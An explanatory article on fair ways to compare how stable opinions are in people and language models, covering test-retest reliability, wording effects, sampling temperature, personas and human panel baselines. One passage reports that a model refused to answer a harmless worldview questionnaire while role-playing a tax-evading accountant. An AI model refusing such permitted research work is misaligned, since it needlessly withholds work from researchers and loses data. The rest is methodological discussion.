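# Fair metrics for comparing the stability of opinions in people and language models

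## How the stability of an opinion is measured

Survey researchers call an opinion stable when the same respondent gives the same answer each time the question is asked. They have measured this in people for decades. Since at least 2021, other researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both people and models change some of their answers when a question is repeated or reworded. Comparing the two is difficult because the measured stability of either depends on how the researcher asks the question and how they record and count the answers.

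Take a question from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on social and cultural values: "How important is family in your life?" An interviewer puts it to a woman in March, and she picks "very important" from a list of four options. In April she picks "rather important". The interviewer then tries "How much does family matter in your life?", and she is back at "very important". Now suppose a researcher sends the same three questions to a language model, in three separate conversations, and gets the same three answers. (The rewording comes from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put each survey item to models in 6 to 20 paraphrases.)

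The woman's answer could have changed for several reasons. She may have changed her mind after a bad Easter with her brothers. Or her view may have stayed the same, somewhere between two options, and she chose one in March and the other in April. Survey researchers treat that kind of change as noise. The wording may also have affected her answer, if "matter" brings different things to mind than "important" does. The setting may have affected it too, if she had a different interviewer, heard different questions just before, or filled in a web form instead of answering by telephone.

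A language model's answers can also vary because of a change of mind, noise or the setting, but the causes differ from those in people. Training fixes the numbers inside a model, and they stay the same between conversations, so nothing corresponds to a change of mind unless the provider swaps in a new version. Noise comes mostly from a random draw deliberately built into the software. The setting covers any instructions that precede the question, the order of the options, and the software around the model. A person and a model can therefore give the same three answers for quite different reasons.

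### True position and error

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a simple model for separating noise from the rest, known as classical test theory. It splits an observed answer x into a true position T and an error e:

x = T + e

"True" has a narrow meaning here. T is the average answer that this respondent would give over endless independent repetitions of this question, with no memory of the earlier ones. It need not be what the respondent believes deep down. The error e is whatever pushes a single answer off that average. Since the errors have no correlation with the positions, the variance of the answers across a group of respondents splits in the same way, and reliability is the share that belongs to the positions:

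reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Researchers cannot observe T directly, but they can estimate reliability by asking everyone the same question twice. The two answers are T + e₁ and T + e₂. If the errors are independent of each other and have equal variance, the answers share only T, so their covariance is Var(T) and their correlation equals the reliability.

Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, point out that correlating an interview with a reinterview usually assumes that no true position has changed and that nobody remembers the earlier answer. With people, both assumptions tend to fail, since real change lowers the correlation and memory raises it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with people who answered again after ten days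 in one survey and after two years in another, and treats the human figure as a lower bound because it includes real changes of opinion. That seems fair for two years, but the bound is less safe after ten days because some people will remember what they said. Having taken part before can also change later answers. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of this for at least some questions in that survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

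A third interview helps to separate real change from noise. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used a method that the sociologist David Heise proposed in 1969. Noise weakens the correlation between any two interviews by the same amount, while real change accumulates, so the first and third interviews resemble each other less than neighbouring ones do. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on:

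reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Suppose answers from neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.63 and answers from the first and third at 0.567. The reliability is then 0.70. A researcher with only the first two interviews would have reported 0.63 and mistaken some real change for noise. The method assumes that the share of noise stays constant and that the first position affects the third only through the second.

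Reliability also depends on how much the group's true positions vary. If every respondent has an error variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8, in a divided group whose true positions have a variance of 4. In a group that nearly agrees, with a variance of 0.25, reliability is only 0.2, although each respondent is just as steady. A single model that answers the same question a hundred times shows only error variance, so it has no reliability coefficient until the researcher decides what population it belongs to.

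One measure of stability is retest disagreement, the probability that two answers to the identical question differ. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and morality, ten times each. Two answers from the same model to the same question differed 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Answers from two different models differed 22% of the time. The study shuffled the answer options on every call, so the 13% includes any effect of option order as well as random variation in the model's answers.

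### The same words and other words

Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a respondent answers the same question when asked again. Parallel-forms reliability measures how consistently a respondent answers differently worded questions meant to ask the same thing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies both to language models and adds stability across model versions and sampling settings, which has no counterpart in classical psychometrics.

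*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) draws the same distinction for text annotation, the sorting of texts into categories. Researchers who employ human coders check whether one coder makes the same decision twice and whether two coders agree. For a model, Barrie and colleagues score agreement between runs of one prompt (the text that goes into the model) and agreement across prompts of similar meaning. The across-prompt score is named after agreement between coders, but it compares one model's answers to several wordings, so in survey terms it is a parallel-forms measure.

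A term for the wording shows why a study needs both kinds of figure:

x = T + w + e

Here w is the shift that a particular wording produces in a particular respondent. When the same question is asked twice in the same words, w doesn't change, so a retest can't separate it from the true position. A model could score perfectly on a retest and still give a different answer to every paraphrase. Comparing answers to two wordings reveals the effect of w, but e also contributes to the disagreement. The part due to wording is therefore the disagreement between wordings minus the disagreement when the same wording is repeated.

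The subtraction works only when both figures come from the same questions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a validation study led by researchers at the company Artificial Societies, reports that people gave the same answer to duplicated personality items about 73% of the time and across paraphrases of value questions about 85% of the time. These figures come from different datasets, with different questions and answer options, so the gap between them does not show that rewording a question makes people more consistent. The nine models in the study ranged from 54% to 99% on the duplicated items, and eight of them never changed an answer across the paraphrases.

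Averaging can also hide w. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also paraphrased an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' average scores changed by only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. But each average pools ten rounds and at least five items, so shifts in single answers may have cancelled out. The result supports the stability of the averages but is weak evidence about any single answer.

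### How a model produces an answer

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a language model, in the strict sense, as a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

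A language model's answer to a survey question with labelled options can be a single random draw from its probabilities for those options. If the model gives 80% to "very important" and 20% to "rather important", two independent draws differ with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 32%. If a rewording leaves those probabilities unchanged, a researcher who asks each version once still has a 32% chance of getting different answers, and may report a sensitivity to wording that does not exist. If the rewording swaps the two probabilities, the answers differ 68% of the time, and 36 of those 68 percentage points are due to the wording.

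Sampling temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before a token is drawn. Lowering it makes the likeliest token even more likely, and raising it gives the other tokens a better chance. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, so the model in the example says "very important" every time. Its retest disagreement falls from 32% to 0%, though the model itself is unchanged. Even at temperature 0, replies can vary because of rounding in the computation, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates, as Lin explains. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at their defaults because neither model accepts a temperature setting.

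Separate conversations share no memory, so a model has access to an earlier answer only if that answer is in its current input. By asking each question in a fresh conversation, a researcher can repeat it without the model recalling its earlier answers, which no survey of people can do. With enough calls, the researcher can approximate the endless independent repetitions in the thought experiment behind T.

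This holds for access through the API, which programmers use. Chat websites may add memory of past conversations or a user's standing instructions, and they typically do not keep the model version or temperature fixed. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate the familiarity of English metaphors in two independent sessions. The ratings correlated at 0.99 through the API and at 0.68 through the ChatGPT website. The comparison does not identify which feature of the website was responsible, but it shows that a reliability estimate applies to a model in a particular setting.

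### What instability is supposed to show

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from the argument that a language model's answers do not express opinions of the kind people have. According to this argument, a person who holds an opinion will give it however the question is phrased, but a model often will not. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) listed consistency under paraphrase as one mark of a system with beliefs. Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) complained that model responses change too easily and carry no "weight". In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) conclude that one answer to a political or value question should not count as a stable belief of the model unless it stays the same when the prompt changes.

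In their own data, stability depended heavily on the kind of change. They tested four model families at temperature 0 and computed, for each item, the share of variants that produced the most common answer. On opinion questions, the average was 0.93 when they swapped in near-synonyms, 0.89 when they rephrased the instruction, and 0.33 when they changed the order of the options. No people answered the same variants, so the data don't show whether 0.89 is low compared with people.

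Survey researchers would not expect people to be perfectly consistent, which would be a score of 1. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) compares the prompt sensitivity of models with research, going back to the 1970s, on how question wording, question order and interviewers affect human answers. People are also inconsistent over time. Antoun and Cernat put reliability at about 0.77 for self-assessments such as satisfaction with life, compared with 0.94 for factual questions. Sociologists still disagree about how far individuals keep consistent attitudes, as *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* (2020) describes. A test of belief that requires the same answer every time would imply that many people have no beliefs, and *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* makes much the same objection to strict definitions.

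*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) accepts that survey design affects people, but argues that changes that don't affect meaning should not move a model's answers drastically. In *Measuring the Machine*, models' answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter, which seems unlikely to affect many people. The evidence on whether option order affects people is mixed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which reversing the options had little or no effect on people, but Chidichimo and colleagues report an American election survey in which the reversal cut the share choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points.

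Evidence that models are unstable is therefore not enough to support the sceptical argument. It also has to show that some changes barely affect people's answers but shift models' answers by more than the models' own noise, which requires a study that puts the same questions to both. High stability would not disprove the argument either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that 23 of 31 models, each answering as 30 simulated respondents, matched or beat a published human retest figure of 0.78, but it warns that answering consistently is different from answering like a human. Even a printed card with an answer on it is perfectly consistent. Shanahan cautions that the word "belief" may not suit what a model says even where it would suit a person saying the same thing. Researchers can measure stability without resolving that question, because they are measuring answers.

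It does require a series of choices, and each of them can change which side looks steadier:

- What stands for a person: the model as such, one run of it, or the model under a persona, meaning a description of someone that the prompt tells it to answer as.
- Which human data serve as the baseline, and how long those people waited between interviews.
- Which changes to a question keep its meaning, and by what criterion.
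- Which sampling temperature makes a fair match for the noise in human answers.
- How to record the answers, including refusals and replies that fit none of the options.
- Which statistic to report, since a correlation, a share of variance and a plain rate of disagreement can rank the same respondents differently.

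## Stating the claim and choosing what stands for a person

Researchers need to decide what they want to show about a model before they choose which people to compare it with. They can use comparisons of stability to support at least four claims: that a model has opinions in the sense people do, that it can stand in for survey respondents, that its score on a questionnaire is a sound measurement, and that a user will get the same answer tomorrow. A result that supports one claim can count against another. The first three claims require different human data, and the last requires none.

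### What each claim requires

If a model had opinions in the sense people do, it would be a single respondent whose answers were consistent. The human figures must therefore come from individuals who each answered the same question twice and also answered more than one wording of it. Percentages for a whole sample are unsuitable because they can stay the same while individuals change their answers. Even if the model's answers were exactly as stable as people's, that would not settle whether it has opinions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, draws on a strict account of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may agree every time that it worries about the future, but anxiety in a person presupposes an experience of time and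 a self that persists, and nobody has established either in a language model.

Models that replace survey respondents have a different target, which is to be as unstable as the population they replace. The study therefore needs data on that population. If a fifth of real respondents switch answers within a month, a simulation in which nobody switches is wrong, even if it looks reliable. Lin asks that simulated answers reproduce human distributions or experimental effects, and that the match hold across changes in prompt format, task design and population.

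A questionnaire score is a sound measurement only if it stays much the same when the questionnaire is repeated or reworded. Single answers may vary as long as the score, usually an average over many items, is stable. Human results serve mainly as a benchmark. According to Lin, established human questionnaires commonly reach reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, and one widely used personality inventory reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. Reliability also limits what a score can predict, since the score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the limit is √0.40, or about 0.63. High reliability alone guarantees little. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time.

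Whether a user will get the same answer tomorrow depends on the product they use, its default settings, and the version the provider is running by then. Test questions should also be worded as users would type them. Temperature 0 gives the steadiest answers but, as Lin points out, may be the setting least like ordinary use. Evidence of reliability also becomes outdated with each new version of a model. A human sample can't show whether a user will get the same answer tomorrow, but a study might still include one for perspective, for instance to see whether a friend or a doctor would be any steadier.

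Suppose a model repeats every answer exactly at temperature 0. That result is good for someone who wants a reproducible questionnaire score but bad for someone who wants a realistic simulation of a survey panel. A user on a chat website learns very little from it.

### Treating people and machines alike

When a study does need people, it has to make sure that differences in answers don't simply come from testing people and models differently. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals, and they address it by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, poor motor control hides what infants know about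 gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface.

Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

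Firestone gives three rules for a fair comparison, each with a case from image recognition:

- Put human limits on the machine. Tiny changes to a picture can make a vision system mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers required the changes to fool systems that looked through a simulated retina, the altered cats also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- Put the machine's limits on people. Vision systems label some patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" because they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
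- Where equal conditions make no sense, give each side the version of the task that suits it. People recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machines showed no such collapse on patches chosen for people, but they did on patches chosen for machines.

All three apply to opinion questions. A person can report only the option she picks, so the study should record one chosen option from the model as well, even when its full probabilities are available. If the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", people should not be able to answer "it depends". A doubled space in a question changes the model's input, but most readers would never notice it. A model that changes its answer because of the space differs from people partly in the input it receives, as the vision systems did before they had a retina.

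Opinions don't fit the scheme perfectly, because no answer is correct. The nearest counterpart to competence is the true position T, which makes the error e a performance limit. The place of the wording effect w is less clear. Someone who thinks models have opinions will treat w as interference with a real position, while a sceptic will treat a large w as evidence that there is no position. A fair comparison can't settle that dispute, but it can show whether the sceptic's standard would also imply that people have no opinions.

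*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested an assumption about people that earlier work had relied on without testing. That work, by two of the same researchers, had found that models could judge whether one sentence follows from another about equally well with helpful, irrelevant and misleading instructions. It took this as a reason to doubt that models use instructions as people do, assuming that people would do badly without a helpful instruction. The new study gave the task to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It collected 597 responses and dropped 93 participants who had answered too fast. Each participant saw one test item first, so that no earlier item could reveal the task.

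With irrelevant instructions, people and models performed similarly. When a remark about Middle English inflections separated the two sentences, people still judged correctly whether the second followed from the first 79% of the time, and the four models did so 67% to 83% of the time. Their results differed when the instructions were misleading. When the prompt asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0 on the original task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, while Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, so these models tended to keep judging whether one sentence followed from the other. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though with a lot of variation.

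These models are old now, and the task has nothing to do with opinions, but it is still relevant that one of two supposedly inhuman behaviours turned out to be human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring a machine against an inflated picture of what people can do. Researchers who study opinions make this mistake whenever they compare a model's consistency with that of an imaginary person who never wavers. They can also go wrong by treating people as all alike. In a small pilot by Webson and colleagues, students who saw the same instruction 32 times interpreted it differently. One student, asked whether sentences were grammatical, decided that "grammar" must also cover whether a sentence was true.

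Webson and colleagues acknowledge that the single-item design is odd for people, who get practice trials in most experiments but here see a lone question with no introduction. For future work they recommend showing both people and models a few examples first. In an opinion survey, though, examples with answers could suggest what to say, so a practice question on a neutral subject seems safer.

Human failings can excuse a model only up to a point. Webson and colleagues withdrew the criticism about irrelevant instructions but maintained that the models' failure to follow misleading ones is a cause for concern. Firestone also accepts that strange machine errors make the technology harder to use, whatever they imply about its likeness to a mind. Lin describes a study in which GPT models reversed many of their moral preferences when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Someone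 who asks such a model for advice gets a verdict that depends on a label. That problem is just as serious for the user whether or not people do the same, so a human baseline has no bearing on the claim about the user.

### An early comparison of people and models

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave people and models the same questions. They assumed that consistency is necessary for having a value but said it is not sufficient, and they did not suggest that models could replace people in surveys. Their roughly 8,000 questions, written largely by GPT-4, covered more than 300 topics in four languages. The human part of the study was much smaller, with 165 Americans answering questions on controversial topics in English. Of these, 84 answered related questions about one topic and 81 answered paraphrases of a question.

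The researchers computed each person's consistency and then averaged over people, which is right for a claim about opinions because the unit is the person. Models with 34 billion parameters or more were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions about one topic, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, on a scale where a complete reversal between "supports" and "opposes" scores about 0.46. The base version of Llama 3, which was not trained as an assistant, scored 0.12.

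At least two features of the design push the human inconsistency scores in opposite directions. People answered everything in one short sitting, with a median of two and a half minutes, so they could remember their earlier answers, while each model prompt was separate. This favours people by helping them stay consistent. But the researchers had only a yes or no from each person, while they used the model's probabilities for each option, which can make people look less consistent. The inconsistency score is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for opposite certainties. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% when the wording changes. The divergence is only 0.03. A person whose leaning shifted by the same amount, and who said "yes" and then "no", would score 1.

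Moore and colleagues say this probably led them to overestimate human inconsistency. When they recalculated with entropy, which here used only the most likely answer on each side, the gap between people and models shrank. The finding that large models were as consistent as people looks more reliable than the finding that some were more consistent.

Later work has partly supported the result. Nearly all the models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested were stable across paraphrases, but Kamal and colleagues found a strong effect of option order, which Moore and colleagues had seen only in their smaller models. Stability across paraphrases therefore can't be used as a measure of stability in general.

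If having values required perfect consistency, many people would have none. The political scientist Philip Converse came close to this conclusion about many survey respondents in 1964. The assumption that values require consistency is more plausible if consistency is treated as a matter of degree and judged topic by topic. Both the people and the assistant models were consistent about women's rights and inconsistent about euthanasia. As Moore and colleagues note, a person can oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it to be illegal, so some of the inconsistency about it may not be real.

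### Four candidates for a person

The simplest choice is to treat **the model as one respondent** and each fresh conversation as a repeated measurement of it. The human equivalent is one person asked on several occasions, so the relevant comparison is how much individuals' answers change when they are asked again. This is the natural choice for the claim about opinions.

A study goes wrong when it counts runs as people. Lin gives the example of analysing 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the margin of error far too small. If 900 of the 1,000 completions are "yes", the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 92%. This is a good estimate of how often this model answers "yes" to this prompt, but it gives no information about other prompts or models. Rewording the prompt might lower the figure to 70%, and running more completions of the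 original prompt would not reveal this.

**One model under many personas.** A study can instead describe a different person in each prompt, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a student in Texas, and treat each persona as a respondent. This provides variation between respondents, which a single model lacks, so the study can compute a reliability coefficient and compare it with one from a human panel. This approach suits research on simulated surveys. The study has to ask every persona more than once to measure retest disagreement.

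The researcher writes the differences between personas into the prompts. Reliability rises with the variance between respondents, so descriptions with sharper political contrasts would raise it without making any persona's answers more stable. The comparison with people is fair only if the personas differ from one another about as much as the people in the human sample do. Lin adds that if a prompt specifies too much, the study may measure how well the model follows instructions.

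How much a persona makes a model answer like a different respondent also depends on the questionnaire. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models one-sentence identities. Telling a model that it was a philosopher did not change its scores on the 18-item questionnaire about how good or safe the world is. The same sentence changed some of its answers to the 42-question survey, and the identity of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer the 18-item questionnaire as the tax accountant, so the sample lost one simulated respondent.

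**Several models as a population.** Lopez-Sola and colleagues treat each of eight models as a subject and give it a questionnaire ten times as repeated measures. This lets researchers test whether models differ from one another more than a single model differs from itself. On the 42-question survey, the disagreement rates given earlier were 13% within a model and 22% between models, so asking one model twice produces well over half as much disagreement as asking two different models. All eight models gave the same verdict every time on 53 of the survey's 119 positions. The survey has no human norms, so its figures can't show whether people are more or less stable than models.

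Eight models also provide less information than eight people would. They share training data and methods, and developers train some models on the output of others, so Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that the models are not independent draws. When every pair of n respondents has correlation r, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent respondents. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the average of eight models is only as precise as that of about 1.8 independent ones. The study therefore concentrates on whether the models agree and on how each one shifts when the prompt changes.

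The 18-item questionnaire has human norms, from 5,171 adults. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compare three standard deviations. The scores of a single model vary least over its ten administrations, the averages of the eight models vary more, and the scores of the people vary most. Each person in the norms contributes only one score, so the human standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, not how much one person varies from one occasion to the next. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are more stable than people.

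The missing figure, the standard deviation within a person, could reverse the conclusion. On the scale for how safe the world is, the standard deviation between people is 0.91 points. Under classical test theory, the standard deviation within a person is the one between people multiplied by √(1 − reliability). That would be 0.41 points if the scale's retest reliability were 0.80, and 0.29 if it were 0.90. A model whose ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.35 would look more than twice as steady as people if compared with the 0.91, but that figure measures how much people differ from each other, not how stable each person is. Compared with the standard deviation within a person, the model would be slightly steadier if the reliability were 0.80 and less steady if it were 0.90.

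One option is to compare a model's answer distribution with the distribution of answers in a sample of people. Models learn from text by very many people, so a model that says "yes" 60% of the time might resemble a divided public more than an undecided person. Moore and colleagues mention that inconsistency can be desirable for this reason, for example when a researcher fills a simulated social network with varied users. In this comparison, stability means that the distribution stays the same.

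Training as an assistant seems to affect how well this works. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' data, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. The assistant version scored below the range on those three. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a similar average does not guarantee a similar spread of answers.

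The base version's answers also varied more between administrations. This is compatible with Moore and colleagues' finding that base models were mostly more consistent than assistants, because they compared distributions of answers. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time under every wording has a perfectly stable distribution, yet two single draws from it will differ 48% of the time. Such a model is stable if it stands for a crowd but very unstable if it stands for one person.

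### Net change and gross change

The difference between a crowd and a person also affects which published human results a study can use. Suppose 1,000 people answer two wordings of a yes-or-no question, and 600 say "yes" to the first. On the second wording, 150 of those 600 switch to "no" and 150 of the other 400 switch to "yes", so the total saying "yes" is still 600. Net change, the shift in the group's distribution, is 0, but gross change, the share of individuals who gave a different answer, is 30%.

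Much of the human evidence on question wording comes from split-ballot experiments, in which each person sees only one version. In a group of 1,000 people, 300 might answer differently under the other wording, half switching from "yes" to "no" and half from "no" to "yes". If 500 people got each wording, about 60% of each half would say "yes", and the researcher would report no effect. Because nobody answered twice, the experiment couldn't detect the 300 people who would have switched. Studies of models usually put both wordings to the same model and count how often the answer flips. If the flip rate is 18%, a careless researcher might compare it with the zero effect found in people and conclude that the model is less stable, even though 30% of the people would have flipped.

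A split-ballot result puts limits on gross change. If p and q are the shares saying "yes" to the two wordings, gross change is at least the difference between p and q, so a large effect means that many people would answer the two wordings differently. Gross change is at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. With 60% on both wordings, it could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, so a null result gives almost no information about individuals. With 60% and 50%, it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

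The table compares the same 1,000 people with three of the candidates, under the assumption that the rewording has no effect on the models' probabilities. Every model flip therefore comes from the random draw.

| Who answers | "Yes" on each wording | Net change | Gross change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 people | 60% | 0 | 30% |
| One model that says "yes" 90% of the time | 90% | 0 | 18% |
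| One model matched to the crowd | 60% | 0 | 48% |
| 1,000 personas at temperature 0, of which 600 say "yes" | 60% | 0 | 0% |

All four are equally stable by net change, but by gross change the models range from perfectly steady to much less steady than people. The matched model's 48% is also how often two people picked at random from this sample would disagree, as if each of the model's answers came from a different randomly chosen person.

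To avoid the mismatch, a study whose only human data come from a split-ballot experiment can compute net change for the model too, by asking each wording many times and comparing the shares. A study that compares flips instead needs people who answered both wordings, and it should measure how many of them would have changed their answer if the same wording had simply been repeated. If 25% would have, only 5 of the 30 points are excess disagreement, the part due to the wording.

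Flip counts for models also tend to pool many questions, while a split-ballot experiment pools many people on one question. A model that reverses its answer on 18 out of 100 questions and never changes the rest can have the same flip rate as one that occasionally changes its answer to every question. The people in the example all answered one question, so their 30% should be compared with the model's figure for that question.

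Gross change also matters when researchers use simulated surveys to plan real ones. A researcher who plans to interview the same people twice, and wants to detect a small shift in the percentage saying "yes", needs to know how many will switch. When net change is close to 0, the standard error of the measured shift is about √(gross change / number of people). If 30% switch, getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes 3,000 people. A researcher who ran a pilot with the matched model would calculate that 4,800 were needed. With the personas, the researcher would find no switching and calculate that almost no interviews were needed.

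## Choosing the human baseline

How stable people's opinions appear depends on the sample, the questions, and the time between surveys. Published retest correlations for political questions run from about 0.3 to above 0.7. A model with a retest correlation of 0.5 would look much more stable than people at the low end of that range and less stable than people at the high end.

### The dispute over non-attitudes

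Most of the human evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. The most famous panel interviewed Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and Philip Converse analysed it in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Between 1958 and 1960, party identification correlated at a little over 0.7, while answers on issues such as foreign aid, housing and school desegregation correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.45. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

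Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and picked an answer because the interviewer expected one. He called such answers non-attitudes. His best evidence was a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year correlation weaker. He proposed that a small group held firm views and everyone else answered at random. If 30% of people never change their answer and the other 70% toss a coin, 65% of people (13 in 20) will give matching answers, because half of the coin-tossers match by luck.

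Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and argued that people had real and fairly steady positions, but the questions were so vague that their answers varied around those positions. This account can produce the same figures. If everyone has a fixed position but gives the opposite answer 22.6% of the time, a person's two answers also match 65% of the time.

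A third interview can't distinguish between these two simple versions, because under both of them 47.5% of people give the same answer three times running. Ten interviews could, because about 30% of people would give the same answer every time if Converse were right, and about 8% if Achen were. Repeating a question that often is impractical with people but easy with a model. If a model's answers to a set of questions match 65% of the time on average, a few more calls will show whether the model is fixed on some questions and random on others, or leans moderately on all of them.

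Achen also found that noise had little to do with people's education or interest in politics, although the non-attitudes account predicts that uninformed people are the noisiest. In newer data, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that answers correlated over ten days at 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans. This is weak support for Achen, because the study used partisanship in place of political interest, which the survey did not measure. The correlations also depend on how much opinions vary within each group.

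John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a different explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), arguing that most people have conflicting thoughts about most issues and answer from whichever thoughts come to mind at the time. A man asked about public spending may think of his mother's hospital ward one day and his tax bill the next. In the interviews they used, people described what had come to mind, and those who mentioned conflicting considerations changed their answers more often.

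On this theory, a person answering a survey resembles a language model drawing from its probabilities. Suppose 70% of a woman's considerations favour a policy. If she bases each answer on one consideration picked at random, two of her answers will differ 42% of the time. If she goes with the majority of three, they will differ 34% of the time, and with five, 27%. People should therefore give more stable answers when a survey gives them time to think of more considerations.

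Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder sided largely with Achen. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), they averaged many questions on one broad subject, such as economic policy or moral issues. Stability rose with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification. The Spearman–Brown formula shows why. If k questions measure the same thing and each has reliability ρ, their average has reliability:

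kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.40, the average of five questions has a reliability of 0.77, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. Averaging doesn't make people's answers to any single question more stable, so comparing a model's single answers with a human scale score makes the model look worse than it is.

The dispute affects how well a human baseline can support the claim that a model has opinions as people do. If Converse was right, a model that is as stable as people on foreign aid has only matched a group who mostly had no opinion. If Achen was right, a bad question made people's answers less stable, and a clearer one would raise the standard the model has to meet. Researchers can guard against both problems by including some questions that people are known to answer consistently, such as which party they identify with, and by reporting the human figure for each question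 separately.

### What a third interview adds

Heise's formula for reliability, (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃, follows from three short equations. Call the reliability of a single answer ρ, and the correlation between people's true positions at the first and second interviews s₁₂. Noise lowers the observed correlations to:

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

The method assumes that the first position affects the third only through the second, so the correlation between the first and third positions is s₁₂ × s₂₃. The observed correlation between those two interviews is therefore:

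r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives ρ. Dividing r₁₃ by r₂₃ gives s₁₂, the stability of the true positions between the first two interviews.

Suppose people answer two questions in each of three interviews, and on both questions their answers in consecutive interviews correlate at 0.50. On the first question, answers from the first and third interviews also correlate at 0.50. Its reliability is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.50 = 0.50 and its stability is 1, so the answers are noisy but nobody has changed position. On the second question, answers from the first and third interviews correlate at only 0.25. Its reliability is 1 and its stability is 0.50, so the answers contain no noise and people's positions have changed a lot. With only two interviews, both questions would have given the same baseline of 0.50. A model whose repeated answers correlate at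 0.80 beats that baseline on both questions, yet its answers are noisier than people's on the second.

Converse's question about power and housing behaved like the noisy question. The formula estimates how much noise there is, but we can't use it to tell whether the noise comes from people without opinions or from vague wording, so it doesn't settle who was right about the question.

Memory can make the reliability estimate too high. If people remember their answers from one interview to the next but not from the first to the third, the correlations between neighbouring interviews rise while the correlation between the first and third stays the same. In the earlier example, correlations of 0.63 and 0.567 gave a reliability of 0.70. If memory raised the 0.63 to 0.66, the formula would give 0.77. The estimate can also be too low if people change their minds and change back before the next interview,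 because these brief changes look like noise.

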